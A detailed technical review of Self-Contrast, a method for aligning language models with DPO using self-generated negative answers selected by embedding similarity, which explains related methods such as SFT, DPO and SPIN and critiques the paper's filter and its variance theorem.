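# Self-Contrast: training language models on self-generated negatives without preference labels

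## What Self-Contrast is and the training methods it builds on

Self-Contrast is a method for fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after they have learned to predict text in general. It starts with a set of prompts, each paired with one good answer. The model writes many more answers to each prompt, and an embedding model (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists) picks out those least like the good answer. The model is then trained to make the good answer more likely relative to them. No human or machine judges which of two answers is better. Xiao Liu, Xixuan Song, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang, of Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, published the method on 31 March 2024 in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*.

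Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of judging answers. Developers usually finish training a chat model with preference labels, which record that one answer to a prompt was judged better than another. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large collection of these labels, each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate and cost an estimated 10 to 70 US cents, and the annotation ran for about nine months. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early batches. The labels also become less useful as models change, since they work best on answers from the model in training or a closely related one. A strong model can judge answers for much less money, but a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning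 from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the training. Liu and colleagues considered labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 expensive too.

But good answers cost money too. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a set of good answers typically costs more than a set of preference labels, because it is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Self-Contrast therefore saves money only for a developer who already has good answers. Liu and colleagues say that most developers do, because an earlier stage of training needed them.

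*Self-Contrast: Better Reflection Through Inconsistent Solving Perspectives* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which prompts a model to correct its own answers. The paper came out in January 2024 and then at ACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that plain reflection repaired only 15.1% of wrong first answers, largely because the model's feedback on itself was overconfident or changed from one attempt to the next. In their method, the model writes several prompts that approach the problem from different perspectives and answers them all. It then compares the answers that differ most and turns the differences into a checklist for revision. They tested this on mathematics and translation. The method doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas Liu and colleagues'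 method trains the model.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The earlier stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: training a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each item in an SFT dataset consists of a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$, which a person or a strong model wrote. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. SFT adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

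$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the reference answers become more likely, and is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. This training produces the SFT model.

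The loss contains no bad answers. Raising the probability of the reference answer lowers the total probability of other answers, but the loss doesn't specifically target the mistakes this particular model tends to make. More training on the same data didn't fix this in the experiments Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their SFT model plateaued or got worse, while its answers were still of lower quality than the reference answers it had trained on.

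### Preference training and DPO

Preference training uses bad answers as well as good ones. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a reward model to score answers in agreement with their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer with score $r_w$ beats one with score $r_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

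Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, and turning that solution around expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. It is shortest with a symbol, $\rho_\theta$, for the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one:

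$$\rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, which starts as the SFT model, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of that model. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less likely the answer $y$ has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ comes from the drift penalty and sets its strength. With a large $\beta$, even a small change in the ratios lowers the loss considerably, so training tends to move the model less far from its starting point.

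The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the SFT model. At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

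The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, though, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer drops faster. The loss also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers, in which the data contain one pair, $y_1$ over $y_2$, and the SFT model never produces $y_3$. Once the probability of $y_2$ has fallen to zero, the DPO loss is at its minimum for any split between $y_1$ and $y_3$ that leaves $y_1$ some probability. A method that relies on making answers less likely has the same problem.

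The formula works on any pair of answers. In labelled-pair DPO, people or another model have ranked the two. SPIN instead uses an answer that no one has reviewed as the rejected one.

### SPIN

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from Chen and colleagues, starts from an SFT model and the dataset used to train it. For each prompt, the current model writes one answer, which is paired with the reference answer from the dataset. The reference answer is treated as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which writes fresh answers to the prompts and is trained again in the same way. In each round, the frozen comparison model is the model produced by the previous round.

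Chen and colleagues present this as a game between two versions of one model, in which the newer version learns to tell reference answers from the older version's answers. Their derivation allows a whole family of loss functions, from which they use $\log(1+e^{-t}) = -\log\sigma(t)$. Within a single round, this makes the loss identical to the DPO loss, except that $\beta$ is written with a different letter. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the process converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, so the dataset limits how good the model can become.

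One of their examples is a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer notes a lack of current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The SFT model's answer, which was used as the rejected response, contained invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, so it was clearly right to reject it. After a round of SPIN, the model gave a general description without figures.

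The reference answer is not guaranteed to be better than the model's own. Zeng and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the reference as the preferred answer if people or models wrote the dataset to a high standard. Even then, the model will sometimes write an answer just as good, and SPIN will train against it. The rejected answer in a pair is called a negative, so a rejected answer that is as good as the reference is a false negative. False negatives presumably become more common over successive rounds, as the model gets closer to its references. Liu and colleagues criticize SPIN for ignoring them and for needing several rounds to compete with training on labelled pairs.

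### What Self-Contrast adds

Their own method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the SFT dataset.
2. Sample many answers to each prompt from this SFT model.
3. Filter the samples, keeping as possible negatives those least similar to the reference answer.
4. Run DPO with the reference answer as chosen and several of the kept samples as rejected, one pair for each.

With its filter turned off and one negative per prompt, Self-Contrast is the same as the first round of SPIN, apart from practical settings such as the optimizer. The filter's main setting is the retained share, the percentage of samples, counted from the least similar, that may serve as negatives. At 100%, the filter removes nothing, so the negative is a random answer from the SFT model, as in SPIN's first round. Both also use the reference answer as the chosen answer, the SFT model as the frozen comparison model, and the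 same loss. Liu and colleagues used this setup as their SPIN baseline, with one random answer per prompt and no further rounds.

Self-Contrast thus adds the filter and uses more negatives, but it leaves out SPIN's repeated rounds. All its negatives come from the SFT model before DPO, whereas SPIN generates new ones each round from the updated model. Chen and colleagues considered this repetition essential because they found that training longer in the first round couldn't match a second round. Liu and colleagues hope that more and better-chosen negatives from a single model will be enough.

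### Why many negatives might help

Self-Contrast rests on Liu and colleagues' intuition that the answers people prefer for a given prompt are usually much alike in form and meaning, while the answers they reject can differ enormously. They illustrate this with the first line of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families. If they are right, one good answer already shows most of what good answers have in common, and each additional bad one adds information. An answer far from the reference would also probably be bad, which supports the filter. The paper's theorem relies on the same assumption.

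In Liu and colleagues' first example, a model is asked for some English swear words. It should refuse, and refusals are all alike, while a bad answer could contain any swear word. The second example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. Every good answer gives 11 and a solution that leads to it, while a bad one can contain any error. In the third, someone with insomnia asks what to do. Liu and colleagues concede that this prompt has no standard answer, but maintain that the preferred answers are still usually on topic, well organised and detailed, and the others short, disorganised or partly off topic.

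The arithmetic example is convincing because there is one right result. The swear-word example depends on deciding that refusing is correct. A developer who wanted the model to help language learners would see a range of good answers to the same prompt. The argument changes in the insomnia example, where the good answers share a manner of writing. One might cover caffeine and bedtimes and another when to see a doctor, and both could be excellent.

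Creative prompts are harder still. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert shows two short poems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT wrote when given the same request for one about an optimistic goldfish. One describes the wonders of a small round bowl in neat rhyming lines. The other is looser, and its fish has a three-second memory that makes every lap feel new. Choosing the better poem is a matter of taste, and Lambert argues that developers turn to preferences precisely when there is no right answer. The intuition behind Self-Contrast is therefore weakest on much of the material for which people collect preference labels.

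Good answers surely vary more for some prompts than for others. Some variants of DPO try to allow for this. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, MallowsPO, as having a separate component for the dispersion of each prompt. But Self-Contrast retains the same share of responses for every prompt in a dataset. If one goldfish poem were the reference answer, the filter could select the other as a negative just because it takes a different approach, and DPO would then train the model away from a good poem.

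## How the negatives are generated and selected

### Sampling the answers

Liu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from the SFT model for each training prompt, or 64 when they wanted 16 negatives, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.0. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the token probabilities. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. At 1.0 neither setting has any effect, so answers are sampled according to the model's own probabilities. Developers of chat products often choose a lower temperature to avoid strange word choices, but a few are welcome here because the method needs bad answers.

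One of the datasets was Nectar, which has seven ranked answers for each prompt. Liu and colleagues used 18,000 of the prompts and took the top-ranked answer to each as the reference. Sampling 32 answers per prompt produced 576,000 answers. Answers in Nectar average about 256 tokens, so if the model's own answers were about as long, it generated nearly 150 million tokens, and twice as many for the runs with 64 samples. Most of these answers are not used in DPO, since a run with one negative per prompt uses 18,000 of them and a run with eight uses 144,000.

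The filter makes the larger sample necessary. On Nectar, Liu and colleagues draw negatives only from the least similar 25% of a prompt's answers. A quarter of 32 is 8, which is too few for a run with 16 negatives, while a quarter of 64 is exactly 16. (They describe the experiment on the number of negatives as using 32 samples throughout, which can't be right for 16 negatives at this setting. Their appendix gives 64.) With one negative per prompt, the method picks at random among eight candidates, but with eight or 16 negatives it has to use every answer that the filter retains.

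### The similarity filter

The embedding model, UAE-Large-V1, turns each sampled answer and the reference answer into a list of numbers, or vector. The filter then computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Write $y^*$ for the reference answer, $y_j$ for the sampled answer number $j$, and $E$ for the embedding model:

$$s(y_j, y^*) = \frac{E(y_j)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y_j)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

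This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and decreases as their directions diverge. The embedding model is given only the two texts, without the prompt.

The filter ranks the answers to one prompt by this score, and the negatives are non-identical answers from the retained share.

Suppose the prompt asks how to hard-boil an egg, and the reference answer recommends 11 minutes in boiling water and then a bowl of cold water. The model writes eight answers, with these invented scores:

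| Sampled answer | Similarity | Good answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice, slightly reworded | 0.95 | Yes |
| Same wording, but 3 minutes | 0.93 | No, the yolk will be runny |
| Same advice plus a tip on peeling | 0.90 | Yes |
| Right time, no cold water | 0.86 | Yes |
| Steam the egg for 12 minutes | 0.82 | Yes |
| A ramble about nutrition that barely mentions a time | 0.77 | No |
| How to poach an egg | 0.64 | No |
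| A pancake recipe | 0.41 | No |

At a retained share of 25%, the filter keeps two of the eight answers, the poached egg and the pancakes. Both are bad, as intended. At 50% it also keeps the ramble and the advice on steaming, which is a false negative. The most instructive mistake in the list, the wrong boiling time, is kept only at 87.5%. By then the filter has also kept three good answers, so no cut-off keeps all the bad answers without including some good ones.

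The instructions published with Liu and colleagues' code use three scripts. The first samples the answers, the second computes and saves their embeddings, and the third builds the training pairs from the cosine similarities. Only the third script uses the retained share and the number of negatives, so a developer can try several settings without generating the answers again. The mode names in the examples, "lastdedup-75" for the least similar 75% and "alldedup" for no filter, suggest that the script removes duplicates in both modes. Duplicates could matter for prompts with short or formulaic answers. If a model refuses a request in the same words 20 times out of 32, the least similar quarter may not contain eight different negatives.

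### How much to keep

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the retained share by training a series of models with one negative per prompt and varying the share from 100% down to 1/16, or two of 32 answers. To estimate how many negatives were really worse than the reference answer, they used an open reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, and counted a pair as correct if the negative scored lower than the reference. They also built a comparison dataset by picking a random answer from those the reward model scored below the reference, so every pair in it is correct by this measure.

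The proportion of correct pairs rose as the retained share shrank, so answers further from the reference are worse on average, at least by the reward model's scores. But Starling's developers trained the reward model on Nectar's rankings, and the references are Nectar's top-ranked answers, so the model may score the references above other answers that are just as good. If it also gives higher scores to text that merely resembles a top-ranked answer, the trend will look stronger than it is.

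The trained models didn't keep improving as the data did. Their scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions, fell once the retained share became too small. Liu and colleagues attribute this to answers very far from the reference, which are more likely to be wrong but also more likely to be irrelevant or too easy to tell from a good one. The pancake recipe is a safe negative, but a model that has been through SFT hardly ever answers a question about eggs with pancakes, so it has little to learn from the comparison. The filter removes both false negatives and hard negatives because both are close to the reference.

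Liu and colleagues support this explanation by comparing distributions of reward scores. They treat the negatives chosen by the reward-model filter as ideal and measure how far the correct negatives from each similarity filter depart from them. Without any similarity filter, the two distributions were very close, but this is almost true by definition, because for any one prompt a random answer that scores below the reference is the same as a random unfiltered answer that happens to be a correct negative. The informative finding is that the distributions were further apart, with fewer hard negatives, when the filter kept only a very small share of responses. The comparison also does not establish that the reward-model filter's mix is ideal. That mix is what remains of the model's answers once the false negatives are removed, and some other selection of bad answers might train a better model.

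Self-Contrast uses a share of 25% for Nectar and for UltraChat, a set of AI-written conversations. For HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, it tests 100%, 75% and 50% and settles on 75%. The paper notes that the setting considerably influences the results but doesn't explain why the datasets differ. The reference answers may be the reason. The reference is the better of two answers in HH-RLHF but the best of seven in Nectar. The better of two is a weaker standard, so distance from it is presumably a less reliable measure of quality. Because the right share varies between datasets, a developer with a new one can't just copy the number and needs a way to measure which share works.

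### Selecting by reward instead

Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, ran into a similar problem while using a reward model to choose both answers in each pair. They sampled many answers to each prompt and scored them. The usual method takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, but the resulting models got worse as the number of samples grew. Since the scores for a prompt roughly follow a normal distribution, they marked seven positions on it: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations to either side of the mean. They then tried all 21 pairings of these positions on four models and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's. Taking the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean, rather than from the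 minimum, worked best.

This explains why more samples could hurt. The lowest of 32 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. With a large sample, the usual recipe therefore selects extremely bad answers. With only 32, the lowest-scoring answer would often be the same one that Xiao and colleagues' method would choose, so their warning matters less at the scale of Self-Contrast than it might seem.

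Xiao and colleagues' result can still serve as a rough check on the similarity filter. If similarity ranked a prompt's 32 answers exactly as a reward model would, the lowest eight would average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest two almost 2 below it, close to the position Xiao and colleagues found best. But keeping only the lowest two means a retained share of 1/16, and Liu and colleagues found that very small shares did harm. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differ in other ways (in Xiao and colleagues' pairs, the chosen answer is also one of the model's own samples). It does fit the idea that the least similar answers make poor negatives because they may be about something else, whereas a low-reward answer can still be an attempt at the question.

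Harder negatives are not always better. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, an ICML 2025 paper, reports that DPO performs worse when preference pairs are too difficult for the model being trained. Its method, Selective DPO, leaves those pairs out and improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. The difficulty a model can handle depends on its capacity. Mistral-7B, the model in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, is small, so some of the near misses that their filter discards might not have helped it.

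### Where similarity and quality come apart

The egg with the wrong boiling time is one example of a general weakness. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Its good and bad answers are identical except for the number at the end, so an embedding model would very probably give them nearly identical embeddings. A correct answer that writes 9.9 as 9.90 and compares 90 hundredths with 11 shares much less text with the good answer, and could easily get a lower similarity score than the wrong answer. The filter would then discard the wrong answer and keep the correct one as a negative.

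Guo and colleagues give the example as a mistake that SFT can leave uncorrected, so discarding it is especially harmful. Their own method also trains a model against its own answers without preference labels, but it adds instructions to the prompt that make bad answers more likely, so fewer of the samples are good to begin with.

Another difficulty is that the filter selects by rank and keeps the same share of answers for every prompt, however good or bad they are. If the model solves the arithmetic problem about Roger's tennis balls in 30 of 32 attempts, the filter still selects eight answers as negatives. At least six of them are correct, and DPO will train the model against them. For a prompt that the model always gets wrong, the filter discards 24 answers that would all have been valid negatives.

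A fixed minimum or maximum similarity would avoid this, and some recent work on reinforcement learning uses one. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a way to teach models languages for which little text exists, with cosine similarity to a reference text as the main reward. If $s$ is the similarity, the reward is zero up to a threshold $\tau$ and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ above it, so with a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.5. The method aims to reward paraphrases as much as the reference's own wording, which is the opposite of the worry about the 9.9 example. That seems reasonable when the task is to convey a given meaning, because quality then depends mostly on closeness in meaning. The threshold is meant to stop training from amplifying noise in low-quality outputs, whereas Self-Contrast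 takes its negatives from that low end of the scale.

Other projects use similarity as a reward. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) proposes it for training a weak model towards the outputs of a stronger one, with an exponent that can give extra weight to the closest matches. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), a model predicts how a passage continues, and the reward is the cosine similarity between its internal vectors for the prediction and for the true continuation. In the paper's examples, the reward captures similarity in meaning where the words don't match exactly, which the paper describes as a useful training signal. However, the continuations are only a few words long, such as "very laid back lodge", so they leave little room for a sound argument that differs from the one in the original text.

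Similarity to a reference is a harder measure to rely on for reasoning tasks. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward for overlap between a model's reasoning and a reference explanation written by a larger model. Overlap was the number of distinct tokens the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined, with a penalty for repetition. This gave the model something to learn from, since it encouraged the use of the right clinical terms, but it worked less well than a reward based on paths through a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Token overlap is cruder than an embedding, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Self-Contrast. However, a weakness identified in the paper probably applies to both, which is that the measure doesn't account for whether the connections between the terms are logically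 valid. An answer can name everything the reference names and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a similarity filter would tend to discard it as too close to the reference to be a negative.

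## What training on one reference answer and many negatives does

### How many negatives become one gradient

Since each negative forms its own DPO pair with the reference answer, Self-Contrast needs no special loss for several of them. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$ and negatives $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the average loss over these pairs has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_m = -\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big],\qquad w_j=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_j)}{\rho_\theta(y^*)}\right)$$

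The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make answer $y$ more likely. The factor $w_j$, the weight on each pair, starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the model learns to separate that negative from the reference. Because the loss is an average over pairs, the reference answer gets about the same upward push with 16 negatives as with one, and each negative gets a sixteenth of the downward push.

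Liu and colleagues train for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of their SFT rate. The batch size is $128m$ pairs, which is meant to keep the number of prompts per step constant. The 18,000 Nectar prompts therefore take about 141 steps whether $m$ is 1 or 16, but with 16 negatives each step covers 2,048 pairs and needs far more computation. If the software shuffles the pairs individually instead of keeping each prompt's pairs together, a batch of 2,048 would draw on roughly 1,940 different prompts, and its gradient would average over many more reference answers as well as more negatives. Some of the benefit of a larger $m$ could then come from the bigger batch.

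### The theorem on negatives and labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues' theorem gives the number of negatives needed to match a given number of labelled pairs. It treats contributions to the gradient as random numbers, with variance $s_1^2$ for a chosen answer, variance $s_2^2$ for a negative, and correlation $\rho$ between the two (unrelated to the ratio $\rho_\theta$). Liu and colleagues assume that $s_1$ is much smaller than $s_2$, which restates for gradients their intuition that good answers are alike.

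The average over $l$ labelled pairs, each with its own chosen answer, has variance $(s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2)/l$. For one reference answer and $m$ negatives, the proof gives the variance as

$$s_1^2+\frac{s_2^2}{m}-2\rho s_1s_2$$

Only the middle term shrinks as $m$ grows. Define

$$\lambda=\frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}$$

which, with no correlation, is the share of a pair's variance that comes from the negative. Requiring the second variance to be no larger than the first gives

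$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\frac1l-1}\qquad\text{provided that}\qquad l<\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

The condition on $l$ is a ceiling. Suppose $s_1=1$, $s_2=3$ and $\rho=0$, so that $\lambda=0.9$:

| Negatives | Variance | Labelled pairs with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Unlimited | approaches 1 | approaches 10 |

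With one reference answer, nine negatives match five labelled pairs, and 36 match eight. No number of negatives matches ten pairs, because adding negatives does not reduce the noise from having only one reference answer.

As printed, the theorem is true but empty. Its inequality compares the expected errors of the two gradients without squaring them. Both gradients have the target as their mean, so the errors cancel and the inequality says that zero is at most zero, whatever the values of $m$ and $l$. The proof compares variances instead, which is evidently what Liu and colleagues meant. (One line of the derivation also has its inequality sign reversed, though the final formula is right.)

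A more serious problem is that the variance formula can give a negative variance. With the same $s_1$ and $s_2$, a correlation of 0.3 and 16 negatives, it gives $1+0.56-1.8=-0.24$. The proof treats the negatives as independent of one another but gives each the same correlation with the reference answer. At most 11 independent variables can each have a correlation of 0.3 with the reference answer, because the squared correlations can't add up to more than 1. A larger set of negatives must be correlated among themselves, so averaging them removes less of the noise.

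Negatives for one prompt probably have a lot in common, since they come from the same model and the same end of the similarity ranking. The subtraction cancels whatever they also share with the reference answer, but not what they share only with each other. If each negative in the example had a correlation of 0.2 with every other, with $\rho$ still 0, the variance could not fall below $1+0.2\times9=2.8$. The ceiling would drop from ten labelled pairs to fewer than four.

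The theorem also assumes that self-generated negatives have the same average gradient as the rejected answers in labelled pairs. Any difference is a bias that a bigger sample doesn't reduce. The bias could help if, as Liu and colleagues think, a model's own answers make better negatives than other models' answers do, because the gradient from labelled pairs would then be the wrong target. Without this assumption, the theorem shows only that averaging over more negatives gives a less noisy gradient, with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues report no measurement of the variances or the correlation, so the theorem can't predict how many negatives are worth using.

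### What the negatives do at the first step

The theorem is about noise. Liu and colleagues don't derive the average direction in which the negatives move the model, but for the first training step it follows from the gradient in a few lines.

At that point every $w_j$ is 1/2, and the negatives come from the very model that is about to change. Suppose there is no filter. The average of a negative's term over the model's own answers is

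$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the pushes from the unfiltered negatives cancel on average in this step, however many there are. This leaves an upward push on the reference answer, in exactly the same direction as further SFT.

With the filter, the pushes no longer cancel. Let $R$ be the set of answers different enough from the reference for the filter to keep, and let $\pi_\theta(R\mid x)$ be the probability that the model's answer is in $R$. The same calculation, restricted to $R$, gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(R\mid x)$. The step therefore makes the reference answer more likely and lowers the total probability of answers in $R$. This is slightly idealised, because the filter ranks a finite sample and the edge of $R$ shifts from one sample to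 the next. If the filter keeps 25% of the sampled answers, $R$ starts with about a quarter of the probability.

Lowering the probability of $R$ raises the total probability of everything outside it. In the hard-boiled egg example, the filter makes poached eggs and pancakes less likely and the other answers, taken together, more likely. Those include the answer that copies the reference's wording but says to boil the egg for three minutes. The filter misses this mistake, and at the first step it can also make it more likely.

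After the first step, the model differs from the frozen SFT model that generates the negatives. From then on, the negatives' effects on the model don't cancel out, even without a filter, and they push it away from its earlier behaviour.

### Where the training would end

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two answers in a pair are independent draws, then

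$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This result holds even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. With unfiltered negatives, $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and at $\beta=1$ the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained model would then reproduce the distribution of reference answers, which is also the aim of SFT.

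At $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose 60% of reference answers end with a short summary, against 50% of the model's own answers, and nothing else distinguishes them. Answers with a summary get a factor of $(0.6/0.5)^{10}\approx6.19$ and the others $(0.4/0.5)^{10}\approx0.11$. Since the SFT model produced both equally often, summaries would rise to $6.19/(6.19+0.11)$, or about 98% of answers, at the optimum. The optimum for SFT would be 60%. The first training step moves the model in the same direction as SFT, but the optimum is well past the rate in the references. One short epoch at a low learning rate may not bring the model close to it.

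Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, also describe SPIN as a way of imitating the reference answers. They note that its loss does not bound the implicit reward, which they consider especially risky on prompts where the reference is no better than the model's own answer, because training can then overfit to an arbitrary difference. They propose a loss with a bounded reward.

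The number of negatives does not appear in Pan and colleagues' formula, so adding more changes the noise but not the optimum. The filter does change the optimum, because it changes $\pi_l$. If half of the references and half of the model's answers repeat the question's key words, then half of the unfiltered negatives would too. But repeating the key words probably makes an answer look closer to almost any reference, so fewer of the filtered negatives might do it, say 40%. The same arithmetic then gives an optimum of 98%, even though the references repeat the key words no more often than the model does. The formula is only a rough guide here, since the filter chooses negatives by comparing them with the reference and the draws are no longer independent.

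How far should the negatives depart from the model's ordinary answers? Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give a formula for the ideal distribution of rejected answers when the chosen ones resemble the SFT model's output:

$$\pi_l(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is a mild tilt. An answer that should become ten times less likely appears among the negatives only about 1.26 times as often, relative to an answer whose probability should stay the same. A filter at 25% is much more drastic, since it makes some answers four times as frequent and removes the rest. The filter may still be reasonable, because the formula describes training that reaches its optimum, and a run that stops early might need a stronger contrast to get the same change.

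### How much the rejected answers matter in practice

Another result from Pan and colleagues is directly relevant to the case without a filter. If the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes fresh rejected answers throughout training, then for small $\beta$ DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had been through SFT and scored 12.7 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. Training on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers, raised the score to 37.6 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with continued SFT. Training on Open Assistant 2 raised it to 19.0 and 18.7, respectively. Self-Contrast never refreshes its negatives, so the approximation gets worse as its model moves away from the SFT model.

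They also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using a reward model to sort five answers per prompt from best to worst. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the UltraFeedback score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answer always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. In a stricter comparison that kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the gap in quality, a larger gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

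For Self-Contrast, this suggests that the reference answers matter more than refining the filter. The negatives still matter, since the worst rejected answers did best on UltraFeedback by two points. Their source seems to matter too. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with rejected answers from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' preference for self-generated negatives, provided the references are good.

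### When the reference answer becomes less likely too

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that DPO tends to make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one because of the logarithm in its loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can therefore dominate training. Both probabilities fell when they trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on a very small dataset, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe drops in probability for a significant portion of chosen answers after only one epoch.

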